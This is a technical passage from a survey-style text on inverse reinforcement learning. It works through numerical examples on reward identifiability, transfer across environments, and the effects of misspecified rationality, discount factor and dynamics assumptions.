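Suppose the learner has inferred shaped rewards of −90 for waiting and 102 for collecting, which come from a potential of −100 in the second state. In the new environment, waiting ends the episode one time in a hundred. Waiting is then worth 0.99 × 0.9 × 2 = 1.78 under the true rewards, but −90 + 0.99 × 0.9 × 102 = 0.88 under the shaped ones. This is less than taking is worth, so the learner will take. Ordinary potential shaping would subtract the 90 only when the agent reached the second state. A reward that depends only on the state and action subtracts it whenever the agent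 waits, which is correct only under the old dynamics.

For rewards of this kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report from their 2023 work that the learner must know the true reward up to an added constant if the reward has to transfer perfectly to every transition function in some region, however small. The constant makes no difference in the tasks they consider, which never end. A single noisy demonstrator leaves one free number per state, so the learner needs either a stronger restriction or more data.

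A stronger restriction is to make the reward depend only on the state. This rules out most potential shaping, because shaping usually gives different rewards to actions that lead to different states. Cao and colleagues prove that the behavior of one demonstrator who follows the maximal causal entropy model then determines the reward up to a constant exactly when, for every non-constant function of the state, the choice of action changes its expected next value in at least one state.

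The condition is simpler when the dynamics are deterministic. Two states are linked if there is a state from which the agent can reach either of them in one step. The data determine a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if chains of links connect all the states. This condition fails for a commuter who alternates between home and the office. With a discount factor of 0.9, adding 1 to the reward for being at home and subtracting 1.11 from the reward for being at the office doesn't affect any of the commuter's choices. The same change does affect them if the commuter can later work from home every day.

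In 2018 Fu, Luo and Levine had some early success with state-only rewards in simulation, using a method they called adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. They learned a reward in one maze and then moved the opening in the wall, and they learned another from a four-legged robot and then disabled two of its legs. In both cases, a new policy trained on the state-only reward performed much better in the changed environment than one trained on a reward that could also depend on the action. Cao and colleagues later found that the accompanying theorem was not precise enough about which actions the agent must have. If there is only one action, for example, nothing about the reward can be inferred from behaviour, however well connected the states are.

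The tests show that the restriction to state-only rewards can work when the task is about reaching certain states. When it isn't, the restriction can produce a single wrong answer. In the two-state problem, the agent chooses between taking and waiting in the same state, so a state-only reward must be equal for both. The learner therefore attributes the whole difference of 0.8 to the prize, and values it at 0.8/0.9 = 0.89. It will conclude that waiting is better at every discount factor, whereas the true rewards favour taking below 0.5. The data can't reveal that the restriction is false in this problem, though they sometimes can in environments with a choice in every state, where most policies don't fit any state-only reward.

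### Learning from several environments

Economists have a similar problem when they predict the effects of a new policy. Cao and colleagues cite Robert Lucas, who argued in 1976 that people's decision rules change when policy changes, so patterns in past decisions are not a reliable guide. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a tax on financial transactions. To predict its effect, we need to know how much investors want to trade, as well as how they trade now.

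Observing the same preferences in a second environment can supply this knowledge. Suppose two Boltzmann-rational demonstrators (with β = 1) have the same rewards in the two-state problem but discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8. The first waits 69% of the time and the second 65%, which reveal differences in value of 0.8 and 0.6. Write t, w and c for the rewards for taking, waiting and collecting:

w + 0.9c − t = 0.8

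w + 0.8c − t = 0.6

Subtracting gives 0.1c = 0.2, so the prize is worth 2. By the first equation, taking then gives 1 more than waiting. This rules out the shaped reward of −98 for collecting and the demonstrator who likes waiting for its own sake. The only remaining ambiguity is that the same amount could be added to both taking and waiting, which never affects the choice between them.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for two demonstrators on the maximal causal entropy model, and Rolland and colleagues restate its condition in a form that is easy to check. Let there be n states, and let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the n × n matrices of transition probabilities for action a in the two environments, with discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Write I for the identity matrix. For each action, put two matrices side by side:

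[ I − γ₁T₁(a), I − γ₂T₂(a) ]

Stacking the results for all the actions vertically then gives one matrix. If the reward depends only on the state and action, it can be recovered up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2n − 1.

The 2n columns correspond to the potentials of the n states in each environment. The rank falls by one for each independent way of choosing the potentials so that both environments produce the same change in the reward. A learner cannot detect such a change in either environment. Constant potentials always provide one such way, so the rank is at most 2n − 1, and the condition requires that there be no others.

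If the two demonstrators differ only in their discount factors, the condition simplifies to the one for state-only rewards, which is that only constant functions have the same expected next value for every action. But it may be hard to find two people who want exactly the same things and have different discount factors that we know. Changing the dynamics is often more practical, because the same person can demonstrate the task twice.

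Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of demonstrators is enough to determine the full reward if some part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A reward for sunshine adds the same amount to every policy's return, so it doesn't affect the demonstrators' behavior. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the agent still can't affect the weather in the new environment. It is more worrying if a learner infers a reward from small investors, who don't affect market prices, and then uses it to trade on a scale that does.

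These results also assume that the reward doesn't depend on the next state. If it does, two environments may not be enough. Suppose a gamble has three outcomes, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in one environment and 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in another. Adding 100 to the reward for each of the first two outcomes and subtracting 300 from the third leaves the average reward unchanged in both. In a third environment, where the probabilities are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2, the same change lowers the average reward by 100.

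### How much data the method needs

When the rank condition holds but nearly fails, the learner needs much more data to estimate the reward precisely. In the example with two discount factors, the learner estimates the prize by dividing the difference between two measurements by 0.1, which multiplies any error in that difference by ten. With 100 observed decisions from each demonstrator, the 95% confidence interval for the prize is about −4 to 8. With 10,000 each, it is about 1.4 to 2.6. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, the learner would divide by 0.01, and even 10,000 decisions each would leave an interval about as wide as the first.

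Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show how badly this can go in a problem with two states and two actions. The true reward is 1 in the second state and 0 in the first. In one training environment, the agent goes to the first state with probability 0.75 whatever it does. In the other, the probability is 0.25, except that one action in one state raises it slightly. The rank condition holds however small this effect is. But the demonstrators have so little control over where they go that the opposite reward, −1 for the second state, explains their behaviour almost equally well. A learner that adopts the opposite reward and moves to an environment where its actions matter more loses about 4.81, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10.

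One proposal is to measure how different two environments are by the angles between their sets of undetectable reward changes. Each set is a subspace, like a line or a plane through the origin. If the subspaces are nearly parallel, apart from the constants they always share, a small error in the data can change the inferred reward a lot. If the angles are large enough, the reward transfers to any dynamics with limited loss, as long as it explains both demonstrators well enough.

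A learner that can choose its environments may therefore need far fewer of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a learner that can observe the demonstrator in any environment. For a reward defined on d states, this learner needs on the order of log(d/ε) environments to identify the reward to within ε. Few real experimenters have that much freedom. For a learner with a restricted choice, the paper gives a method that repeatedly picks whichever available environment will rule out the most candidate rewards.

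*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that can request demonstrations in any of a fixed list of environments. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change the weight of an object or the friction of a surface, but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The learner first goes through the list in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests demonstrations in the environment where they should be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, judged by how much the demonstrator's policy there would change if those parts were different.

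They prove that after n rounds, the worst loss across the listed environments shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of how many are listed. This guarantee begins only after the first phase, which the proof requires to be longer for longer lists. In their experiments, a much shorter first phase worked well, and the learner needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. In environments outside the list, some error may remain no matter how much data the learner gets.

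The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and are weighted sums of known features of the state and action, and that the demonstrator follows the maximal causal entropy model with a known rationality parameter. If the assumed parameter is wrong, Villin and colleagues can still bound the loss, but the bound has an extra term proportional to how suboptimal the demonstrator is.

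## Errors in the assumed rationality of the demonstrator

So far we have assumed that the learner has the right model of the demonstrator and that the only difficulty is that several reward functions fit the data. In practice, the model is always somewhat wrong. The learner may overestimate how careful the demonstrator is, assume the demonstrator is equally careful in every situation, or be wrong about how the demonstrator makes mistakes. Some of these errors don't change how the learner would act, while others reverse its choices.

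### What it means to tolerate an error

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave a definition that separates the two cases. As before, f is the behavioural model that the learner assumes, and g is the process that really turns rewards into behaviour. The definition also needs a standard for when an inferred reward is good enough. Skalse and Abate use the same policy order as the stricter standard and the same optimal policies as the weaker one. Call two reward functions equivalent if they meet whichever standard applies. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if:

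1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent
2. every policy that g can produce is also the policy that f gives for some reward function
3. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), R₁ and R₂ are equivalent
4. f and g are not the same function.

Condition 1 is the main part of the definition. A demonstrator whose true reward is R₂ follows the policy g(R₂), and the learner infers some reward R₁ for which its own model gives the same policy. The error in the learner's model is harmless if R₁ is always equivalent to R₂.

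Condition 2 excludes data that are impossible under the learner's model. If a learner assumes that the demonstrator never randomises, and the demonstrator then chooses differently on different days, the learner's inference depends on the details of its algorithm. Skalse and Abate exclude such cases because they want results that apply to every algorithm. They expect this to matter little for the noisy models, because a sensible algorithm would treat an action it never observes as rare rather than impossible.

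Condition 3 requires the learner to get an equivalent reward when its model, f, is true. Skalse and Abate include this condition even though the model is false, because without it f could count as robust by coincidence. Suppose f gives the same policy for two very different reward functions. A learner that observed this policy could not tell which of the two was the true one. But if g happened never to produce that policy, the learner would never face this problem, and f would count as robust.

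Condition 4 only ensures that the word "misspecified" applies. If f and g are the same, nothing is misspecified, and the other conditions reduce to the earlier test for whether ambiguity is harmless.

There is a simple way to find every error that a model tolerates. If f meets condition 3, it is robust to exactly those processes g, other than f itself, that can be written as

g(R) = f(t(R))

where t replaces each reward function with an equivalent one. In other words, the real demonstrator must behave as the assumed one would if it had a different but equivalent reward. To see that this is enough, suppose the learner observes g(R₂) and infers R₁. Then f(R₁) = f(t(R₂)), so R₁ is equivalent to t(R₂) by condition 3, and therefore to R₂. It is also necessary. By condition 2, each policy g(R) is the policy that f gives for some reward function, and by condition 1 that reward function is equivalent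 to R.

A model can therefore tolerate errors only if the behaviour it predicts depends on something that the standard ignores. If equivalent rewards always give the same policy under f, then f(t(R)) equals f(R), so g cannot differ from f. With the two noisy models, g can differ, because their predictions depend on the scale of the reward, which doesn't affect the policy order.

### A rationality parameter that is wrong everywhere

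In the two-state problem, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 waits 69% of the time because waiting is worth 0.8 more than taking. A learner that assumes β = 2 infers a gap of only 0.4, because a demonstrator with that β would need only half the gap to wait as often. The learner halves the gaps in the same way in every state of every problem. In the two-state problem, one reward function that fits the halved gaps is 0.5 for taking, 0 for waiting and 1 for collecting, which is half the true one.

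Doubling β has the same effect on behaviour as doubling every reward, because multiplying all rewards by a positive constant multiplies Q⋆ by the same constant, and the policy depends only on the product of β and Q⋆. The inferred reward is therefore the true reward times the true β divided by the assumed one, apart from potential shaping and next-state redistribution. None of this affects the policy order, however large the error in β. For example, a learner that assumes β = 100 infers a gap of 0.008 and still ranks every policy correctly.

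The same is true of the weight α in the maximal causal entropy model. Halving both α and every reward halves the soft Q-function, which leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and Abate prove for each of the two noisy models that a wrong value of this parameter is the only error that preserves the policy order for all reward functions.

The true value of β may even depend on the demonstrator's reward function as a whole. The same person might have a β of 1 when playing carelessly for pennies and a β of 5 when playing for a house. A learner that assumes one value for both will still rank policies correctly in each case, provided the demonstrator's β is the same in every state of a given problem.

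But a ranking of policies isn't always enough. Suppose a machine could make sure that the demonstrator waits, for a penalty of 0.6 on the same scale. This is worth doing for the true gain of 0.8 but not for the inferred gain of 0.4. A machine that has to balance two people's rewards has the same problem, because it will favour whichever person's rationality it underestimates.

### A rationality parameter that varies between states

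People are more careful in some situations than in others. A driver may pay close attention at junctions and very little on an empty road. Suppose the better action is worth 1 more in both situations, but β is 1 on the empty road and 3 at the junction. The driver then chooses the better action 73% of the time on the road and 95% of the time at the junction. If the learner assumes that β is 1 everywhere, it will infer that the better action is worth 1 more on the road and 3 more at the junction.

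The learner still ranks the actions correctly in each situation, but it gets the relative importance of the two decisions wrong, because it now treats a mistake at the junction as three times as bad as it is. Rescaling the whole reward cannot triple one gap and leave the other unchanged, so this error is not among the changes that the theorem on policy orders allows.

This error does no harm to a learner that can take the best action everywhere. It matters when the learner has to accept a worse action in one situation to get a better one in another. Suppose a machine's sensors can't distinguish the road from the junction, which are equally common, so it has to take the same action in both. Moving left is better by 2 on the road, and moving right is better by 1 at the junction, so the machine ought to move left. With the same values of β as before, it infers gaps of 2 on the road and 3 at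 the junction, so it moves right and loses an average of 0.5 per decision. An algorithm that optimises imperfectly can go wrong in a similar way if it works on the junction first.

This kind of error is bounded, at least when each episode consists of a single decision. If two situations are equally common and the true gap is 1 in both, inferring gaps of 1 and 3 puts the learned reward at a STARC distance of 0.23 from the true one. Inferring gaps of 1 and a million raises the distance only to 0.38. With more situations it can be larger, but it stays below 0.71, the distance between two reward functions at right angles. The learner stretches the gaps by different amounts but never reverses one, so the angle between the learned and true rewards stays below 90 degrees.

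### Demonstrators who usually do the best thing

The weaker standard, that the inferred and true rewards have the same optimal policies, allows much larger errors in the model of the demonstrator. Skalse and Abate prove that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality meets this standard exactly when, in each state, the real demonstrator takes every action with positive probability and its most probable actions are those with the highest Q⋆. The suboptimal actions can otherwise have any probabilities.

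The learner infers the differences in value between actions from the ratios of their probabilities, so it always assigns a higher value to a more frequent action. The best action under the inferred reward is therefore the demonstrator's most frequent action, whatever process produced the frequencies.

In the problem with one state and three actions, suppose the rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0. The demonstrator takes the best action nine times in ten and otherwise picks one of the three at random, so it takes the first action 93.3% of the time and each of the others 3.3% of the time. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 infers that the other two actions are both worse than the first by log 28, or about 3.3. It identifies the best action correctly but greatly overestimates how much worse the second is, since the true difference is only 0.1. This error matters only if the learner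 fails to find the optimal action.

The result is also symmetrical. If two behavioural models both have the demonstrator sometimes take every action and favour the best ones, and both can produce every policy that uses all the actions, then each is robust to misspecification with the other. A researcher who only wants the optimal policy therefore doesn't need to know which of these kinds of noise affects the demonstrator.

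The condition is stricter than planning requires, because the demonstrator must take equally good actions equally often. If the demonstrator favours one of two equally good actions out of habit, the learner will infer that the other is worse, but it will still choose one of the best actions.

### When the most frequent action is a mistake

If a learner infers a reward by assuming the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, planning with that reward in the training environment means taking the demonstrator's most frequent action in every state. The resulting policy avoids the demonstrator's random mistakes but always repeats systematic ones, as with the demonstrator who waited out of habit.

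A demonstrator can mislead the learner even when the demonstrator fits a standard model perfectly. For example, one who fits the maximal causal entropy model can mislead a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality, because the entropy bonus may draw the demonstrator away from the action with the highest expected return.

Suppose an agent must enter one of two rooms and then choose one of ten options there. The choice ends the episode. In the open room, every option is worth 0. In the narrow room, one option is worth 1 and the other nine are worth −100. Entering a room gives no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent should enter the narrow room and take the good option, for a return of 0.9.

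A demonstrator on the maximal causal entropy model with α = 1 values the rooms as follows:

open room: log(10 × exp(0)) = 2.30

narrow room: log(exp(1) + 9 × exp(−100)) = 1.00

After discounting, the open room is worth 2.07 and the narrow room 0.90. The demonstrator therefore enters the open room 76% of the time, although all it gains there is the bonus for choosing at random.

A Boltzmann-rational learner with β = 1 infers from this that entering the open room is worth 1.17 more. The choices inside the rooms also show that the options in the open room are equally good and that one option in the narrow room is far better than the rest. The learner can explain all of these choices by assigning a reward of 2.07, exactly the discounted bonus, to walking into the open room. It will then plan to enter the open room every time, for a true return of 0.

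Whether this is an error depends on what the bonus represents. If the demonstrator enjoys having a choice, the learner is right to count that as part of what the demonstrator wants. Skalse and Abate, however, treat only R as the demonstrator's preferences. They offer caution about mistakes as a reason for the bonus, but that doesn't explain this case, because a demonstrator in the narrow room would almost never pick a bad option and so has no mistakes to guard against.

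The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the options in the open room are worth 1.5 each and the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1. The open room is better by 0.45, and the demonstrator enters it 61% of the time. A learner that assumes maximal causal entropy with α = 1 would expect 93%, because under that model having ten good options makes the room more attractive. To explain the lower figure, it infers that the demonstrator assigns a reward of −2.07 to entering the open room. It will then choose the narrow room, even though the demonstrator usually chose correctly.

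How much the two models disagree depends on α. In the original version of the example, the demonstrator prefers the open room only if α is above 0.43, since the bonus there is 2.30 times α and the narrow room is worth 1. More generally, in a task with n actions that never ends, future bonuses can shift the comparison between two actions by at most γ α log(n) / (1 − γ). If the best action is better than all others by more than this, the demonstrator also chooses it most often. With ten actions and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.21 when α = 0.01, but 20.7 when α = 1, which offers little reassurance. The two models also agree closely when all the available actions lead to similar amounts of later choice. For example, if the second state of the two-state problem lets the demonstrator leave with nothing, a Boltzmann-rational learner that observes a maximal causal entropy demonstrator infers a gap of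 0.91 instead of 0.8.

Skalse and Abate found no intuitive description of all the errors that the maximal causal entropy model tolerates under the weaker standard. Under the general rule, the real demonstrator must still act as a maximal causal entropy agent would under some reward with the same optimal policies. This is hard to check from behaviour, unlike the condition on most frequent actions. They conclude that the model is less robust than the Boltzmann-rational one and more robust than the optimality model.

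### Why the optimality model tolerates no error

A learner that assumes the optimality model, and sees the demonstrator wait ninety-nine times and take once, must treat the two actions as equally good. It may then take every time, losing 0.8 on each attempt. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 would infer from the same data that waiting is better by log 99, or about 4.6. This exaggerates the gap but leads to the right choice.

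Skalse and Abate prove that the optimality model isn't robust to any misspecification. Under the stricter standard it fails condition 3, because a perfect demonstrator's behaviour doesn't determine the policy order except in the smallest environments. The weaker standard requires only the right set of optimal policies. If the demonstrator uses all the actions that are tied for best, two reward functions give the same behaviour if and only if they have the same optimal policies. Any process that behaves differently for some reward function will therefore lead the learner to a different set of optimal policies.

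If the demonstrator uses only some of the tied actions, the model fails condition 3 under the weaker standard as well.

The optimality model's weakness is that it treats rare actions the same as frequent ones. A learner could keep only the most frequent action in each state, discard the rest as mistakes and then apply the optimality model. It would find an optimal policy for the same broad class of demonstrators as the Boltzmann-rational learner does. But a learner that discards actions as mistakes is in effect using a model with noise.

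### How slight an error has to be

Under these theorems, whether an error matters depends on its kind, not its size. A rationality parameter that is wrong by a factor of a hundred doesn't affect the policy order, while one that is 1 in one state and 1.01 in another does. If mistakes are equally bad in both states, the learner will infer that they are 1% worse in the second. This fails the stricter standard, but for single decisions the STARC distance between the inferred and the true reward is only about 0.0025. A model can therefore be "not robust" to an error that barely changes the inferred reward.

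A small change in the demonstrator's behaviour can cause a large loss for a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality. If the demonstrator takes the better of two actions 51% of the time, the learner will choose that action. If the figure is 49%, it will choose the other one. The change in behaviour is hardly noticeable, but the loss is the whole difference in value between the two actions, which may be large if the demonstrator is bad at an important decision. The learner still chooses the best action in every state where the demonstrator takes that action most often.

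Skalse and Abate acknowledged that their 2023 definition can't distinguish small errors from large ones. They later gave a second version, in which conditions 1 and 3 require the two rewards to be within a distance ε of each other instead of equivalent. The rule for finding tolerated errors carries over for the two noisy models when STARC is the distance. For an error to be tolerated, the real demonstrator must behave as the assumed one would with a reward at most ε from the real demonstrator's true reward.

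When error is measured as a distance between rewards, a wrong model can succeed where the correct one would fail, which is impossible under exact equivalence. Suppose two reward functions lie 2ε apart and produce the same behaviour. A learner with the correct model might infer one when the other is true, and be wrong by 2ε. A learner whose wrong model always leads it to a reward halfway between them is never wrong by more than ε. But two rewards within ε of the same inferred reward can't be more than 2ε apart, so if the real behaviour is compatible with rewards further apart than that, no choice of model can guarantee an error of at most ε.

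### When a wrong rationality parameter does matter

A wrong rationality parameter is harmless only if the learner is free to rescale the reward. Suppose the learner already knows that taking gives 1 and waiting gives 0, and that the prize is worth either 2 or 3. The true value is 2, and the demonstrator has β = 2, so it waits 83% of the time. If the learner assumes β = 1, it expects the demonstrator to wait 69% of the time for a prize of 2 and 85% of the time for a prize of 3. With enough data, the learner will become certain that the prize is worth 3, and would give up a guaranteed reward of 2.5 to get it. Skalse and Abate state that a model stays robust when we restrict the set of possible rewards, but for the rationality parameter this holds only if the restricted set includes the rescaled rewards.

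Assuming the wrong β can also hurt the learner when data are limited. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or use one fixed value for every kind of feedback. They simulated people giving feedback in small grids where the reward depends on the colours of the cells. The learner made only five queries to choose among 1,000 candidate reward functions. When the simulated person was very noisy, a learner that first estimated β did about as well as one that knew it, and much better than one that assumed β = 1.

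They found that overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. A high value makes the learner treat every choice, including mistakes, as strong evidence. Suppose a learner thinks there is a 90% chance that waiting is better by 0.8 and a 10% chance that taking is better by the same amount, and then sees the demonstrator take once. Its confidence that waiting is better falls to 80% if it assumes a β of 1, and to 14% if it assumes a β of 5. With unlimited data, correct choices would outnumber the mistakes in either case, but after five queries they may not.

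Ghosal and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that a low estimate of β is safe. If the person never makes a mistake, they claim, the true reward fits the data at least as well as any other, whatever β the learner assumes. This is not true in general, and their proof leaves out the denominator of the choice probability. Suppose the true rewards for three actions are 1, 0.9 and 0, and the person chooses the first. At an assumed β of 1, the true rewards give this choice a probability of 0.44, while rewards of 1, 0 and 0 give it 0.58. The learner will therefore select rewards that set the chosen action further above the others. Both reward functions recommend the same action here, so the error does no harm to a planner. Their practical advice, to err on the low side when β is uncertain, is better supported by the simulations, although a learner that assumed a β of zero would learn nothing.

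#### Combining several kinds of feedback

The problem gets worse when a learner combines different kinds of feedback. People may be much better at saying which of two routes they prefer than at steering a robot along the better one. In one simulation, Ghosal and colleagues set β at 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for emergency stops, where the person chooses the point at which a robot should halt. If the true reward of one option is 1 higher than that of another, a learner that assumes β = 1 throughout will estimate the difference as 10 from many comparisons and as 0.1 from many demonstrations. No rescaling of the reward can correct both estimates, just as none could correct a parameter that varies between states.

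In this simulation the learner also chose which kind of feedback to request, based on how much it expected to learn from each. The assumed β therefore affected both its choice of questions and its interpretation of the answers. To separate these effects, the researchers gave the learner the correct β values for one step, both or neither. Correct values mattered more for choosing questions, because a learner that assumes β = 1 underestimates how reliable the comparisons are. In another simulation, where demonstrations were the most reliable kind of feedback and β = 1 was too high for all three kinds, correct values mattered more for interpreting the answers.

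Even if β is the same for all kinds of feedback, its value affects which kind is most useful. When β is high, the learner gets more information from demonstrations, because the person picks one course of action out of very many. When β is low, the person's choice among so many options is close to random, and most of the options would reveal little about the reward even if chosen. The learner can then get more information from a comparison, because it can select two options whose differences are informative. The common practice of starting with demonstrations and refining the result with comparisons may therefore be a poor choice when the person's choices are very noisy.

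Ghosal and colleagues also ran a study with seven people, each of whom gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They made demonstrations difficult by having the controls slip. For each reward function, they estimated β from the person's feedback on the other four. Using this estimate instead of assuming β = 1 improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was especially large when the learner could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. The study shows that estimating β can help with real people, but with so few participants and an interface designed to produce errors, it doesn't show how large the benefit usually is.

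Researchers can estimate β in this way only from feedback for which they already know the reward, such as when they tell people which colours to aim for. Otherwise, behaviour reveals only the product of β and the reward. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that one could instead average over the unknown rewards, but the estimate would then depend on how large the learner expects those rewards to be. They also note that it may be hard to get people to adopt a given reward function for calibration, though this has worked in a driving simulator. People may also be more or less careful when following instructions in a test than when pursuing their own goals, which would make the estimate wrong for the behaviour the learner wants to interpret.

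## Errors in the assumed discounting and dynamics

A learner can model exactly how often a demonstrator makes mistakes and still assume the wrong discount factor, by misjudging how patient the demonstrator is, or the wrong transition function, by misjudging how likely the demonstrator's actions are to succeed. Either error can change which policies the inferred reward favours, whereas a wrong rationality parameter only rescales the reward.

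### No error is small enough to be safe

Skalse and Abate prove two results about the discount factor. They hold for any behavioural model that gives the same policy for rewards that differ by potential shaping, as all three standard models do, and for any environment where the agent's action affects the next state at least once. Write γ₁ for the discount factor that the learner assumes, γ₂ for the demonstrator's own, and γ₃ for the one at which we compare the inferred reward with the true reward. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, then for every choice of γ₃:

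1. the inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true one
2. no tolerance ε below 0.5 is large enough to guarantee that the STARC distance between the two rewards is at most ε.

They prove the same two results for the transition function, with next-state redistribution in place of potential shaping. The results apply even if the assumed dynamics are wrong about only one action in one state. Any behavioural model that computes the policy from the optimal Q-function is vulnerable to such an error, because next-state redistribution never changes the Q-function.

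Under Skalse and Abate's definition, orthogonal rewards are 0.71 apart. A distance of 0.5, which they describe as the distance between nearly orthogonal rewards, corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. A reward of zero everywhere is also 0.5 from any reward that favours some policies over others, so a learner that ignored the data and always returned zero would never be more than 0.5 from the true reward. When the discount factor is slightly wrong, the theorem rules out any guarantee better than 0.5.

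### Two demonstrators with the same behaviour

The proof in Skalse and Abate (2024), *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, relies on pairs of demonstrators who behave alike but have different rewards. In the two-state problem, suppose one demonstrator has rewards of 0 for taking, 0.9 for waiting and −1 for collecting, and another has the opposite rewards of 0, −0.9 and 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, both are indifferent between taking and waiting, so if they are Boltzmann-rational, each waits half the time.

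Now suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.95, and we compare rewards at 0.95 too. Waiting is worth −0.05 under one demonstrator's rewards and 0.05 under the other's. The two reward functions rank policies in opposite orders, so their STARC distance is 1. But the learner gets the same data from both demonstrators, so it must infer the same reward for both. By the triangle inequality, that reward is at least 0.5 from one of the true rewards.

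This argument works whenever γ₃ differs from the demonstrator's discount factor. If the two are equal, γ₃ must differ from the learner's discount factor, and the learner may then choose the wrong reward from those it can't tell apart. At 0.95, for example, it can't distinguish rewards of 0, 0.95 and −1 from rewards of 0, −0.95 and 1. At 0.9, waiting is worth 0.05 under one set and −0.05 under the other. The learner could return either, so it would fail even if its model were true. The proof for dynamics has the same two cases.

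The transfer theorems supply nearly opposite pairs of rewards for every possible policy, including those of demonstrators with strong preferences. The problem is therefore not limited to strange test cases like a demonstrator who is indifferent to everything, or to small disagreements like the 0.05 difference between the two rewards over the value of waiting.

A more serious limitation is that the proof uses the learner's error only to ensure that two discount factors differ. The harm comes from potential shaping, and a learner with the correct model has the same problem if it later plans with a different discount factor. The theorems therefore don't show how much harm the wrong assumption does by itself. That harm depends on what the learner does with the reward, and on how wrong the reward remains once we exclude arbitrary shaping.

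### When the errors cancel

Skalse and Abate compare the two rewards at a single discount factor. In practice, a learner that never discovers its mistake would plan with the inferred reward at the discount factor it assumed during inference. The errors in the reward and the discount factor then cancel, and the learner finds a policy that is optimal for the demonstrator. This result is not one of Skalse and Abate's theorems, but it follows from the Bellman equation in a few steps.

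Let Q₂ be the demonstrator's optimal Q-function, computed from the true reward with the true discount factor and dynamics. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational and the learner knows β, the policy reveals Q₂ up to a constant in each state. The learner looks for a reward function R′ whose own optimal Q-function Q₁, computed with the assumed discount factor and dynamics, would produce the same policy. That requires

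Q₁(s, a) = Q₂(s, a) + k(s)

for some number k(s) in each state. Such a reward always exists. Whatever numbers we choose for k, we can rearrange the Bellman equation to get

E₁[ R′(s, a, s′) ] = Q₂(s, a) + k(s) − γ₁ E₁[ k(s′) + max over a′ of Q₂(s′, a′) ]

where E₁ is the average over next states under the assumed dynamics. Adding k(s) to every action in a state doesn't change which is best. So the actions that look best to the learner, with its wrong reward and wrong discount factor, are the ones that really are best for the demonstrator.

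In the two-state problem, taking is worth 1 to the demonstrator and waiting is worth 1.8. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.95 might infer rewards of 1 for taking, 0 for waiting and 1.89 for the later prize, which make waiting worth 0.95 × 1.89 ≈ 1.8. A learner that assumes 0.5 would have to infer a prize of 3.6 to give waiting the same value. Both will wait, and so will a learner that picks any shaped version of these rewards. The optimal policy therefore doesn't depend on the size of the discounting error or on which candidate reward the learner picks. This also holds if the learner assumes the wrong β.

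The cancellation is less reliable for a demonstrator on the maximal causal entropy model. The learner then matches the soft Q-function, so it reproduces the demonstrator's policy if it keeps the entropy bonus, but it may choose badly if it plans without the bonus. In the earlier example with two rooms, the bonus that draws the demonstrator into the worse, open room is worth 0.9 × 2.30 = 2.07. A learner that has the right α but assumes a different discount factor γ₁ subtracts 2.30 × γ₁ instead. It still finds that the narrow room is better if γ₁ is above 0.51, but below that it subtracts too little and enters the open room.

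When the learner assumes the wrong dynamics, the errors cancel only if it also plans with the wrong transition function. Suppose a demonstrator chooses between a safe reward of 1.5 and a gamble that yields 4 half the time and otherwise nothing, so the gamble is worth 2. A learner that thinks the gamble succeeds 80% of the time, and knows all the rewards except the 4, will infer a reward of 2.5 for success, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. If it plans using the 80% estimate, it will correctly choose the gamble. If it learns its policy by trial and error in the real environment, the gamble will average only 0.5 × 2.5 = 1.25 under the inferred reward, and the learner will settle on the safe option.

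This matters for a robot that infers a reward using a faulty simulator and then trains in the real world. The discount factor is different because the programmer sets it, so a learner that trains by trial and error still uses the assumed value unless somebody changes it.

### When correcting the discount factor makes things worse

Suppose somebody finds out that the demonstrator's discount factor is 0.9 and changes the planner's setting from 0.95 to match, but keeps the reward the learner has already inferred. Any potential shaping in that reward then no longer cancels. With rewards of 1 for taking, −19 for waiting and 21.89 for collecting, waiting is worth 1.8 at 0.95 but only 0.7 at 0.9, so the planner switches from waiting, which is right, to taking, which is wrong. To benefit from the better discount factor, the learner has to infer the reward again.

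Even without this change, the cancellation covers only the optimal policy. A policy that makes mistakes loses, relative to the optimal one,

E[ sum over t of γᵗ × (what the action at step t loses) ]

where an action's loss is the difference between its Q-value and that of the best action in the same state. The learner knows these losses exactly, because they are the gaps that it inferred from behaviour. But it uses γ₁ᵗ to add them up when it should use γ₂ᵗ.

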